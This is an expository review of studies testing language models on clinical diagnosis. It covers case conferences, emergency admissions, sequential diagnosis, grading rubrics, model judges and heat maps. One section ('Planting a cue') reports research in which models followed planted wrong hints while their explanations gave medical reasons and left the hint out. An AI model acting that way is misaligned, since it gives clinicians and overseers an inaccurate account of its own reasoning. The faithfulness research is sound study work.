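Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. Two internists scored each of the model's lists of possible diagnoses from 0 (nothing close to the right diagnosis) to 5 (the list contains the right diagnosis). The right diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. An earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of these cases. On those 70, o1-preview listed the exact or a very close diagnosis 88.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

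A list of possible diagnoses can earn full marks without putting the right disease first. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, preprint, 2024) includes a case of infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. The model listed anthrax first, tularaemia second and the right infection third, and its list scored 5, the maximum.

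The researchers also asked the model which tests it would order next. In 136 cases, the two physicians judged its plan correct in 87.5%, helpful in 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. One plan that earned the top mark proposed about a dozen laboratory tests, scans and other procedures. One of the unhelpful plans had 20 items but left out the blood ammonia level, the test the patient's doctors had used. Ordering everything on such a list would be expensive for the patient and require drawing a lot of blood, but the scoring did not account for this.

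### Written reasoning, treatment and probabilities

o1-preview wrote up its reasoning at four stages of the encounter for each of 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching collection. Two physicians graded the write-ups on R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a note documents clinical reasoning. o1-preview earned full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, GPT-4 on 47 of 80, attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 28 of 80, and residents (doctors still in specialist training) on 16 of 72. R-IDEA measures only the reasoning as written, so a perfect score doesn't show that this reasoning produced the diagnosis.

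The physicians' and GPT-4's scores came from an earlier study. The new graders rated only o1-preview's notes, so they saw no human notes mixed in to hide the source. A slightly more generous pair of graders would have widened the gap. The next two experiments, on treatment decisions and on a set of older cases, also used scores from earlier studies.

Brodeur and colleagues used the same virtual patients to count "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must consider even when they are unlikely. From the first presentation alone, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents listed. In a quarter of the 18 cases, it left out more than a third of the dangerous conditions. Eighteen cases are too few to show that the groups are equal, but this measure is the closest to patient safety, and the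 model did not have the large lead on it that it had on written notes.

The gap was widest in the treatment cases, five vignettes scored with a rubric that 25 physician experts had developed. The median score was 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources. This is the rubric that allenlimd criticised for not deducting points for unnecessary tests. The median of 34% for practising doctors also suggests that it gives points for many things they would do but not bother to write down.

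For the five primary-care cases that tested probability estimates, the preprint lists the medians. Some of them are below, in percent.

| Estimate | Reference range | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42 | 70 | 72 | 80 |
| Breast cancer, after a positive test | 3–9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 50 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, after a positive test | 2–11 | 10.9 | 68.7 | 70 |
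| Urinary tract infection, before the test | 0–1 | 15 | 25.6 | 20 |
| Urinary tract infection, after a positive test | 0–8.3 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

The model's estimates were far closer to the reference ranges than the clinicians' were for breast cancer and the heart, and about as wrong as theirs for the urinary infection. For the infection, the model went from 15% before the test to 90% after it. By Bayes' theorem, that multiplies the odds of infection by about 51, while going from 1% to 8.3%, the top of the reference ranges, multiplies them by about 9. The model started too high and then gave the test far too much weight, as clinicians also did. It may well have learned this overconfidence in tests from what doctors write.

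### Seventy-six emergency patients

The last experiment used real patients. The researchers drew a random sample from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, taking people who came to the emergency department and whom the hospital then admitted to general medicine or intensive care. The published analysis covers 76 of them. Both o1 and GPT-4o read the text of each patient's record as it stood at three points:

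- At triage, the record held the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis, and the first vital signs.
- After the emergency physician's evaluation, it also held the history, the examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the physician's own thinking about the case.
- On admission, it added the ward team's notes, including their assessment and plan.

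Two attending internists read the same text and wrote their own lists. Two others set the reference standard by reading the whole record, including later visits, and agreeing on the final diagnosis. They then scored every list, capped at five diagnoses, without knowing whether a physician or a model had written it. The table gives the number of patients whose list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

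| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The differences were significant at the first two points but not at admission. Triage is the most informative comparison, because by admission the record contains the treating doctors' conclusions, which a model or physician could copy. Even at triage, o1 led the better physician by only nine patients. The two physicians differed from each other by four patients at triage and seven at admission, so the gap could have been noticeably larger or smaller with another pair.

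A fair comparison depends on the raters not recognising the model's style. The researchers used software to convert each answer into a ranked list of diagnoses in a common format, with abbreviations spelled out. An emergency physician checked 100 of the lists against the originals and found one error. The raters also guessed whether a human or a model had written each list. One answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and guessed correctly 15.2% of the time, and the other did so 94.4% and 3.1% of the time.

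Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, which is mostly right. But if these percentages are shares of all the lists, the first rater guessed the source of 16.4% of them and was right on 15.2%, or about nine guesses in ten. This rater could apparently recognise the source of roughly one list in seven. The second rater's guesses were little better than chance. Since the two raters resolved disagreements by discussion, some knowledge of the source could have influenced the final scores, though probably not enough to explain the gap at triage.

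The raters gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists (54%), with a κ of 0.51. The statistic κ measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ can be low even when raters agree nearly all the time. On the test plans from the case conferences, the two raters agreed on 87% but κ was only 0.26. Two raters who each gave top marks to a random 90% of plans would agree on 82% by chance, which leaves little room to do better. The emergency scores were more spread out, so chance agreement was lower, and the calculation evidently gave partial credit for near misses such as a 4 against a 5. A κ of 0.51 is moderate agreement. Random disagreement between raters adds noise equally to everyone's scores, so it makes the gap between o1 and the physicians less certain without favouring either side.

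Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) illustrates the results with a lupus patient whom o1 diagnosed correctly. Every patient in the sample was ill enough to be admitted. The study left out people whom the emergency department sent home, so it can't show how often o1 would suggest a serious disease to someone who had none.

Brodeur and colleagues list other limits. The model and the physicians worked only from text, whereas a doctor at the bedside also sees how ill a patient looks and hears the distress in their voice. The emergency patients came from one hospital, and the experiments covered only internal and emergency medicine. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding who needs treatment first and where each patient should go, and scoring a list of diagnoses doesn't test those decisions. The journal version's title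 omits the word "superhuman", which was in the preprint's title.

### Whether the model had seen the cases

The comparison described earlier, of case conferences from before and after o1-preview's training cutoff, found a non-significant difference of 6 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from −10 to +23 points, so the result is compatible with either no memorisation or a substantial amount.

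Unpublished cases are a better safeguard against a model having seen the cases in training. Six vignettes came from a 1994 study of diagnostic software, whose cases researchers have kept private to prevent prior exposure. The median score was 97% for o1-preview, 92% for GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. After adjustment for differences between cases and participants, o1-preview led those physicians by 20.2 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 40.9. So o1-preview still scored higher on unseen cases, but the interval includes zero, and six cases were too few to establish the lead.

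The emergency records, from a Boston hospital, are also private, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for o1's result at triage. This makes the emergency experiment the most convincing of the six, although its gap is not the largest.

### Twenty-one models and an answer key

Rao and colleagues asked the models about differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis and treatment, along with miscellaneous questions, as each of the 29 MSD Manual cases unfolded. Each model went through every case three times, which produced 16,254 responses. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a model that got one stage wrong still received the information for the next.

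According to the release, every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the final diagnosis. The Manual's questions ask the reader to select all the answers that apply, and a medical student checked each response against the answer key. A response counted as a failure if it missed any correct option or included an incorrect one.

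This rule turns small error rates on individual options into large failure rates on whole questions. If a model judges each of eight options correctly 82% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only about 20% of the time (0.82^8). A final diagnosis usually has a single right answer, so the rule lowers a model's score much less there.

### The PrIME-LLM score

To sum up performance in one number, Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in the five kinds of question on five spokes of a wheel, join the points, and divide the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. With accuracies a to e in order around the wheel, this works out as

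PrIME-LLM = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. The researchers used the area of the radar chart because they wanted to reward balanced ability, and an average can hide a weak stage. But the penalty for uneven ability is fairly small. A model that is 80% accurate at every stage scores 0.64, while one that is perfect at four stages and gets nothing right at the fifth has the same average and scores 0.60. A model that never produced a usable differential diagnosis could therefore score only 0.04 below a balanced model with the same average. The score also depends on the order of the spokes. If two stages are at 50% and the rest are perfect, the score is 0.65 when the two are adjacent and 0.60 when they aren't.

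The PrIME-LLM score separates the models more than plain accuracy does, but largely because it multiplies accuracies together. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and squaring those figures gives 0.66 to 0.81, close to the range of PrIME-LLM scores. The two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98).

The formula also helps interpret the 80% failure rate. If Grok 4's accuracy on differential diagnosis were 20%, its score could not exceed 0.68 even with perfect accuracy on everything else. To reach 0.78, it needs at least 45%. The accuracies used to calculate PrIME-LLM must therefore include credit for partly correct answers. The paper's regression also suggests this, since accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 21 points below accuracy on final diagnosis. That is a real weakness, but much smaller than the gap between 90% and 20%.

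### Why the two studies disagree

The results conflict mostly because the studies scored answers differently. In the *Science* study, a list with the right disease in third place could earn full marks. In the *JAMA Network Open* study, the same list would fail if it omitted one disease in the key or added one that the key excluded. A model that usually lists the right disease, but whose other choices may differ from an expert's, does well under the first rule and badly under the second.

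The choice of models explains less of the difference between the studies. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off, which probably held back some newer models. Models designed for reasoning scored 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, against 0.67 for the others. But o1, the model from the emergency experiment, was one of the 21 models tested, and it still failed most of the differential questions.

Results also depend on the stage of the case. *Science*'s case conferences gave the model a nearly complete file, while the MSD Manual's differential questions come early in a case. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested models on 104 difficult cases in three stages. With only the history and examination, o1-preview's leading diagnosis was right in 40.2% of cases, and adding basic laboratory results and imaging raised this to 53.9%. Physicians in the emergency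 experiment also did worse with less information, and they trailed o1 by the most at triage, the earliest stage.

No physicians answered the MSD Manual questions, and Rao and colleagues state that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. But they also write that clinicians keep uncertainty open while models settle on single answers too early. Their scores cannot support this claim, because a model that lists one disease too many gets the same failing mark as one that stops too soon, and nobody knows how often a good internist would match the key exactly. Only one student scored each response, so the study also has no κ to measure how consistently the students applied the rule.

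The evidence still shows that models are less accurate early in a case than at the end, and that their lists of possible diagnoses often differ from an expert's. Whether these differences would harm patients depends on what a doctor does with the list. An extra disease on it may lead to an extra scan or biopsy, and neither study measured the effects of those extra tests.

### Asking for the evidence and paying for it

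*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 case conferences from 2017 to 2025 into step-by-step exercises. A physician or a model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example that doctors in Argentina evaluated a 52-year-old man for fever and respiratory failure. At each turn, the physician or model can ask about the history or examination, order tests, or end the case by committing to a final diagnosis.

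Another language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full case file and releases a finding only when asked for it specifically. For example, it accepts an order for a complete blood count but rejects "blood work" as too vague. In a pilot, the gatekeeper answered "not available" when a test was missing from the published case, but the player could then tell that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers had the gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possibly problematic and judged that none revealed the diagnosis.

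Each visit costs $300 and covers any number of questions, and an order for tests ends the visit. A program matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up its price in a large American health system's 2023 price list. Someone who asks questions, orders a blood test, asks more questions and orders a scan pays $600 plus the price of both tests. The prices are approximate, but they penalise long lists of tests like those that earned o1-preview high scores.

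A third model, o3, graded each final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct because treatment would be largely the same. This judge might have favoured the best diagnostic system, which also ran on o3. Physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
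|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a single language model play five doctors discussing a case. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. One picks up to three tests that would best separate them, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that add little, and one checks the others' work. In the cheaper setting, the method barely improved o3's accuracy but cut its spending by about 70%. The physicians spent slightly more than MAI-DxO, so lower spending does not explain their low score.

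Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) covers the journal version, which *Science* published on 22 October 2026. One example in the journal version, according to the Chinese report 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), is a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disorders and settled on a combination of causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The same report notes that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck to a first impression in this way, the error that Rao and colleagues suspected.

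Nori and colleagues kept the newest 56 cases out of development to guard against memorisation. Many of these, but not all, were published after the models' training data ended, and the other 248 cases were older. The short opening text also gives limited protection, because a model trained on the published case may identify it from two sentences and order the right test.

### Which physicians, with which resources

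Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), put MAI-DxO's accuracy at more than four times that of experienced physicians. The journal version allows a fairer comparison. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO diagnosed about 83% of the cases correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference material and 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and web searches.

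Looking things up raised the physicians' score by 14 points, to 36%, and cut MAI-DxO's advantage from about 3.7 times their score to 2.3 times. Doctors look things up when a case puzzles them, so 36% is the more realistic baseline. On records from American emergency admissions, where cases are less unusual than those in case conferences, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians also worked without specialists. 박 relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that they were internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a hospital. A language model is trained on the literature of every specialty, so comparing it with one generalist partly measures breadth of knowledge. That breadth is a much greater advantage in a clinic with no specialist nearby than in a teaching hospital.

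A specialist can still outperform the models. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, language models matched or surpassed a mid-career physician on the examination overall, and ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes on the matching questions. On questions built around a patient's case, the best model scored up to 25 points below the chief physician. The study used one examination and one chief physician, but the same models would have looked better or worse than "physicians" depending on which of the two doctors the researchers had recruited.

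## Expert review of the model's explanations

Some researchers ask clinicians to grade a model's explanation as well as its diagnosis. In Brodeur and colleagues' *Science* study, o1-preview's written reasoning earned full marks almost every time. The meaning of such a grade depends on the rubric, what the graders know about the text, and how well they agree.

A rubric divides "good reasoning" into separate questions and describes what earns each mark. Blinding stops graders from favouring a model they like. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked five physicians to rate three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted on an internet forum. They hid the models' names and shuffled the order of the answers. Each response also needs at least two graders, because one grader gives no measure of agreement. For marks on a scale, researchers often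 use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which in its simplest form is

ICC = variation between responses / (variation between responses + disagreement between graders)

An ICC of 0.8 means that about four-fifths of the variance in marks comes from real differences between the responses. The marks can still be wrong, because graders who all like confident prose will agree with one another.

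### What a rubric can grade

The September 2026 rubric by Jiang and colleagues has seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, handling of time, uncertainty, safety and communication. Graders score from 1 to 5 using written descriptions. For the validity of the reasoning steps, a 1 means a basic error invalidates the conclusion or could lead to harmful treatment, and a 5 means the response explicitly ties its inferences to the evidence. A correct diagnosis with invalid reasoning should score poorly on this item.

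Some of the rules would have changed results described earlier. Graders judge a differential diagnosis by the information available at that point in the case, so it doesn't lose marks just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't ranked first. They judge proposed tests by whether they suit the patient, so a model can't raise its score by ordering every test. They flag dangerous errors separately, and good marks elsewhere can't cancel a flag. The case writers must define those errors before they see any responses.

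Jiang and colleagues limit the rubric to the reasoning expressed in a response because graders see only the text. They describe a score as a judgement about one response to one prompt, not as direct evidence of the model's internal process, its general competence or any benefit to patients.

The rubric is untested, and nobody knows whether two graders using it would agree. Jiang and colleagues note that an older tool for assessing trainees' reasoning reached only fair-to-good agreement even with trained examiners.

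### Good explanations of wrong diagnoses

*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how models' explanations change as a case loses information. The study used five versions of each of 40 rare cases from published reports. The first was the complete narrative, and the second removed only the name of the diagnosis. The third removed the strongest clue, the fourth removed or blurred the two strongest, and the fifth left out most of the distinctive details, such as the patient's age or findings specific to the disease. The study tested two small models on every version, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B.

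Two graders marked each response on seven dimensions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, without knowing which model had written it. This gives 40 × 5 × 2 × 7 × 2 = 5,600 marks. The grading took about 1,000 hours but covers only 40 patients. The researchers describe the marks as expert-physician annotations, although only two of the four graders were licensed physicians and the other two were senior interns. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.802.

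GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the complete narratives to 32.5% on the sparsest versions, but the quality of its writing barely declined. It still scored 0.881 for communication on the sparsest versions, compared with 0.453 for diagnostic precision, and its score for depth of justification never fell below 0.50, even when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case, a baby had a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but both models placed it further down, in the duodenum, and argued fluently for that location.

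The drop in accuracy is less dramatic than it looks because the complete narratives named the disease. The published failure percentages imply that GPT-4o-mini scored 65% on the second version, which removed the name, so that deletion accounts for 30 of the 62.5 points lost. GPT-4o-mini's prompt also helped its style by including a worked example and asking for a "rich, educational" account in the manner of a senior clinician, while HuatuoGPT's did not.

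Ajmal M. and colleagues also searched the reasoning behind each wrong answer for the correct diagnosis and found it in 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's 86 failures and 44.0% of HuatuoGPT's 100. They suggest that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to commit to it. However, the prompt told both models to list three to five possible diagnoses and eliminate the unlikely ones. Physicians also make the ordinary diagnostic error of considering the right disease and then ruling it out.

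### When another model does the grading

Because expert time is expensive, many researchers have a language model grade the responses. Ajmal M. and colleagues gave four language-model judges 142 responses that the human graders had failed (a mark of 0.25 or less). Each judge saw the case, the rubric, the response and the correct diagnosis. A mark of 0.75 or more counted as approval. The totals exclude a few unusable answers from two of the judges.

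| Judge | Failed responses that it approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 of 142 (47.9%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80 of 141 (56.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 126 of 142 (88.7%) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 of 138 (100%) |

These totals combine an easy task, checking the diagnosis, with a harder one, judging the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the responses that had failed on differential reasoning. A judge that has the right diagnosis can compare it with the response. It has no answer key for whether a model weighed the alternatives properly, and a well-organised list of alternatives looks like good reasoning.

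The test included only failures, so it can't show how often a judge rejects good work, and a judge that rejected everything would have scored a perfect 0%. All four judges were also small models, and stronger ones have done better. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) averaged the marks of a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They compared the jury with panels of two specialists in South Africa, who had scored 330 diagnoses from 1 to 5. The jury was stricter than the panels.

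A second set of specialist panels rescored 30 of the same responses, which shows how far people agree on this task. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, the main paper from the same project, reports that the jury's marks for reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the first panels' marks, compared with 0.31 for the second panels. Rouillard and colleagues also looked at diagnoses that the first panels considered dangerous. The jury's safety mark was at least three points higher than the first panels' mark in 4.2% of these, compared with 16.7% for the second panels. The 16.7% appears to be two cases out of 12, so the comparison only suggests that the jury was safer.

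Model judges also do well when the task is already divided into small yes-or-no questions. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), the model judge matched the consensus of 12 senior physicians on whether a diagnosis was correct in all 100 sampled cases, and on 96 of 100 rubric items. But Rouillard and colleagues cite an assessment in Rwanda in which the best judges matched experts on only 4 of 11 criteria and did much worse on text in Kinyarwanda.

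A model can judge a final diagnosis fairly reliably when it is given the correct answer, as in Microsoft's study of sequential diagnosis, where physicians rarely disagreed with its judgments. When a model scores reasoning, its scores need to be checked against clinicians' scores on the same kind of response. Rouillard and colleagues did this with their 330 human scores, fitting a curve that converts the jury's strict scores to the specialists' scale.

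Model judges may also give their own writing higher marks. Ajmal M. and colleagues found that HuatuoGPT marked its own responses 0.096 higher than the other judges did. But HuatuoGPT gave generous marks to nearly every model, so this gap would appear even without self-preference. Rouillard and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.041 on the five-point scale between each judge's marks for its own company's models and its marks for others.

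### Why matching scores do not rule out pattern matching

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* uses the same jury's marks to argue that ten models were not matching patterns superficially. The models diagnosed up to 300 patients from a Johannesburg hospital and justified each diagnosis. The jury's marks for diagnosis and for reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.85.

A model that picks a disease from a shortcut and then writes the textbook explanation for it would produce the same correlation. Its explanation would resemble the specialists' reasoning and get a high mark when the pick was right, but would argue for the wrong disease and get a low mark when the pick was wrong. The correlation therefore doesn't help distinguish such a model from one that reasons from the findings to the diagnosis.

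The scoring strengthened the link between marks for diagnosis and reasoning, because the rubric defines good reasoning as reasoning that matches the specialists' account, and one jury marked both. Each evaluator's marks for diagnosis, reasoning and safety tend to rise and fall together, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 for the human panels and 0.73 to 0.88 for the jury's members. The main paper states that the jury had no access to the specialists' reasoning, but Rouillard and colleagues write that it did. If the main paper is right, the jury had little except the correct diagnosis to compare the reasoning with, which would link the two marks even more closely.

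The jury never saw the patient's records, so it could not check whether a finding that a model cited was really there. Specialists who knew the case could also be lenient. In one published example, a patient had sudden weakness on the right side and difficulty speaking. The specialists wrote that the CT scan showed no bleeding, which left a blocked artery as the most likely cause. The model wrote only that the CT images "would help rule out" a bleed, without stating what they showed. The specialists still gave its reasoning 5 out of 5.

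An accident in the same study gives better evidence of what the models used. The researchers first supplied the radiology reports as images too small for a person to read, then repeated the test with legible ones. Six of the seven models listed did better with legible reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro's combined score rose from 2.90 to 3.28, while Claude Opus 4.1's did not improve. Most of the models evidently used the text of the reports, even though they also had the scans.

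### Finding the facts and finding the evidence

Narrower marking criteria can show where an explanation goes wrong. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,536 test items in Chinese and linked each medical claim in the marking scheme to a passage in a source document. A reader who doubts a mark can look up the passage behind it.

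The ten models answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly. They did far worse on 365 items that presented a real patient's laboratory report and left the model to recognise the clinical problem. For example, if the patient has fatty liver disease, the model might need to estimate liver scarring. It would have to pick out the relevant results, calculate a risk index from them, cite the rule for interpreting the index, apply that rule to the patient and recommend what to do.

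| Step | Mean score of the ten models |
|---|---|
| Identifying the clinical information | 0.770 |
| Calculating | 0.392 |
| Matching the evidence | 0.165 |
| Applying the evidence | 0.366 |
| Making a recommendation | 0.160 |

The low score for matching evidence should be interpreted carefully, because a response had to both state the rule and name a source for it to earn those points. Every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it, so some responses presumably used a rule correctly without citing it, as a busy doctor might. The weak recommendations are harder to excuse. The models also averaged 0.955 for avoiding a list of critical errors, but a response that commits to very little could avoid most of them.

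Longer answers scored higher. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and its score rose. The score therefore partly depends on how much a model writes.

A program scored the responses, and three physicians who had not helped write the criteria checked 1,296 of its judgments. Its agreement with their majority vote was κ = 0.861, compared with an average of 0.810 between each physician and the others. Individual physicians reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether a response had applied the evidence correctly. All the checked responses came from one model, and the check did not cover the benchmark's 852 simpler written scenarios.

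### Whether similar cases get similar reasoning

If an experienced physician has a stable script for a kind of illness, her reasoning about two similar patients should overlap. Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, looked for this overlap in language models. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, each diagnosed 50 cases from *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences under three prompts, producing 750 written explanations.

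GPT-5.4 converted each explanation into a graph whose links show which findings support or count against which diagnoses. In one graph, a model first put a scarring lung disease of unknown cause at 60%, then changed its answer to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, after nodules and swollen lymph nodes counted against the first diagnosis. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs against the original explanations and judged 98.4% of the links correct.

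Patel sorted the cases into 20 clusters by organ system and similarity, and scored how alike the models' graphs were. The average score was nearly the same for cases in the same cluster (0.475) and cases in different clusters (0.472). Scores were also nearly the same when two models both diagnosed a case correctly (0.488) and when both were wrong (0.484).

These numbers make the comparison look stronger than it is, because the similarity score hardly measures medical content. Patel calculated that about 89% of the score came from the general shape of the graphs, which was much the same for every case. Another 11% arose because most graphs contained no descriptive terms such as "acute-onset", and the formula treats two empty lists as identical. Shared findings and diagnoses contributed about 0.3%. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, almost the same as real pairs of similar cases.

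Patel then scored the medical content alone. Similar cases overlapped more than dissimilar ones, but both figures were close to zero (0.0021 and 0.0006). The measure is also unreliable, since converting the same explanation twice gave a similarity of only 0.43. Patel therefore claims only that these graphs show no detectable stable scripts, and leaves open whether the models have any. Patel did not compare the models' explanations with physicians'. The case conferences are also chosen for being unusual, so two difficult lung cases may share few findings.

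### Planting a cue

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by adding something to the question that is likely to influence the answer. Afolabi and colleagues took 100 medical licensing questions and added a line pointing to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". They checked whether the model followed the hint and whether its explanation mentioned the hint.

| Model | Chose the wrong hinted option | Switched to it from another answer | Mentioned the hint |
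|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 72% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 82% | Almost never |

These models are no longer current, but the result is clear for GPT-5 and Gemini. On most questions, the hint changed their answer, and their explanation gave medical reasons instead of mentioning the hint. Claude was more open about the hint but no more resistant to it.

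Explicit hints are unnatural, and a student might also trust one in an exam. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a more clinical version of the test, in which the cue is a colleague's opinion, a patient's belief, a local practice or a figure for a disease's prevalence. A grader then decides whether the model was swayed by the cue, used it only to check a finished answer, mentioned it but chose a different answer, or ignored it. A model that silently follows a colleague's opinion can write the same text as one that reached that answer unaided. To tell them apart, researchers need the model's answer to the same question without the cue, which Afolabi and colleagues collected.

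Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the words in the question that supported each step of their reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the stated steps often did not drive the answer, but it is weak evidence because the remaining clues can be enough to reach the same answer. For example, one question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, and a good doctor could identify the rare inherited syndrome with one of those clues missing.

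They also report that blanking out a step helped more often than it hurt, but the two rates have very different denominators. GPT-5 had 92 right answers that could become wrong and only eight wrong answers that could become right, so a few lucky corrections produce a high rate. Blanking out a step lowered its accuracy by two points on average.

The physicians who rated the answers to forum questions gave GPT-5 the highest marks for accuracy and completeness and flagged no invented facts in its answers. In the hint test, which is a different task, the same model's explanations omitted the cause of most of its answers, and no rater could have seen that from the text.

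### Heat maps over images

Explanations of an image model's output are usually heat maps rather than text. A heat map colours the parts of an X-ray that supposedly influenced the model's score most. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses feature maps from a late layer of the network, which still roughly preserve location in the image. It weights each map by how strongly it raises the score for a diagnosis, adds the weighted maps together, and enlarges the resulting coarse grid to cover the X-ray.

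Researchers often check such a map against a radiologist's outline of the disease:

overlap = area in both the map and the outline / area in either

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven kinds of heat map with radiologists' outlines of disease. They measured overlap as the area shared by the map and the outline, divided by the total area the two cover. If a radiologist outlines 400 pixels, the map highlights 600 and they share 200, the overlap is 200 / 800 = 0.25. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located disease less accurately than a separate group of radiologists did. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

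A close match between the map and the outline would still not show that the model relied on signs of the disease. A chest drain often lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats, so a model that recognises only drains could produce a map in the right place. A poor match is also ambiguous, because the model may rely on the wrong area or the method may misrepresent which areas the model relies on.

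Another check tests whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) erased a trained network's learning by replacing its weights with random numbers. A map that explains the network should then change completely. Grad-CAM's maps did change, but some other methods produced nearly the same maps as before, because they mostly traced the edges in the image. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran this test on chest X-rays and also checked whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. Each of the eight methods failed at least one test.

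LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Afolabi and colleagues make the related point that these methods identify the influential features but not the association the model has learned between them and the disease.

Heat maps are more useful for suggesting which features a model relies on than for confirming it. In the COVID-19 study, the heat maps led DeGrave and colleagues to the side markers, but only the swapping experiment showed that the markers affected the predictions.

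## Trials and studies in clinics

Scores for accuracy or written explanations measure how a model performs alone. In a clinic, the person using it may enter only part of the relevant information, ignore a correct answer or follow a wrong one. A randomised trial captures these effects. Researchers randomly assign which doctors or patients get the model, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare the groups' decisions, the time they take or the patients' outcomes.

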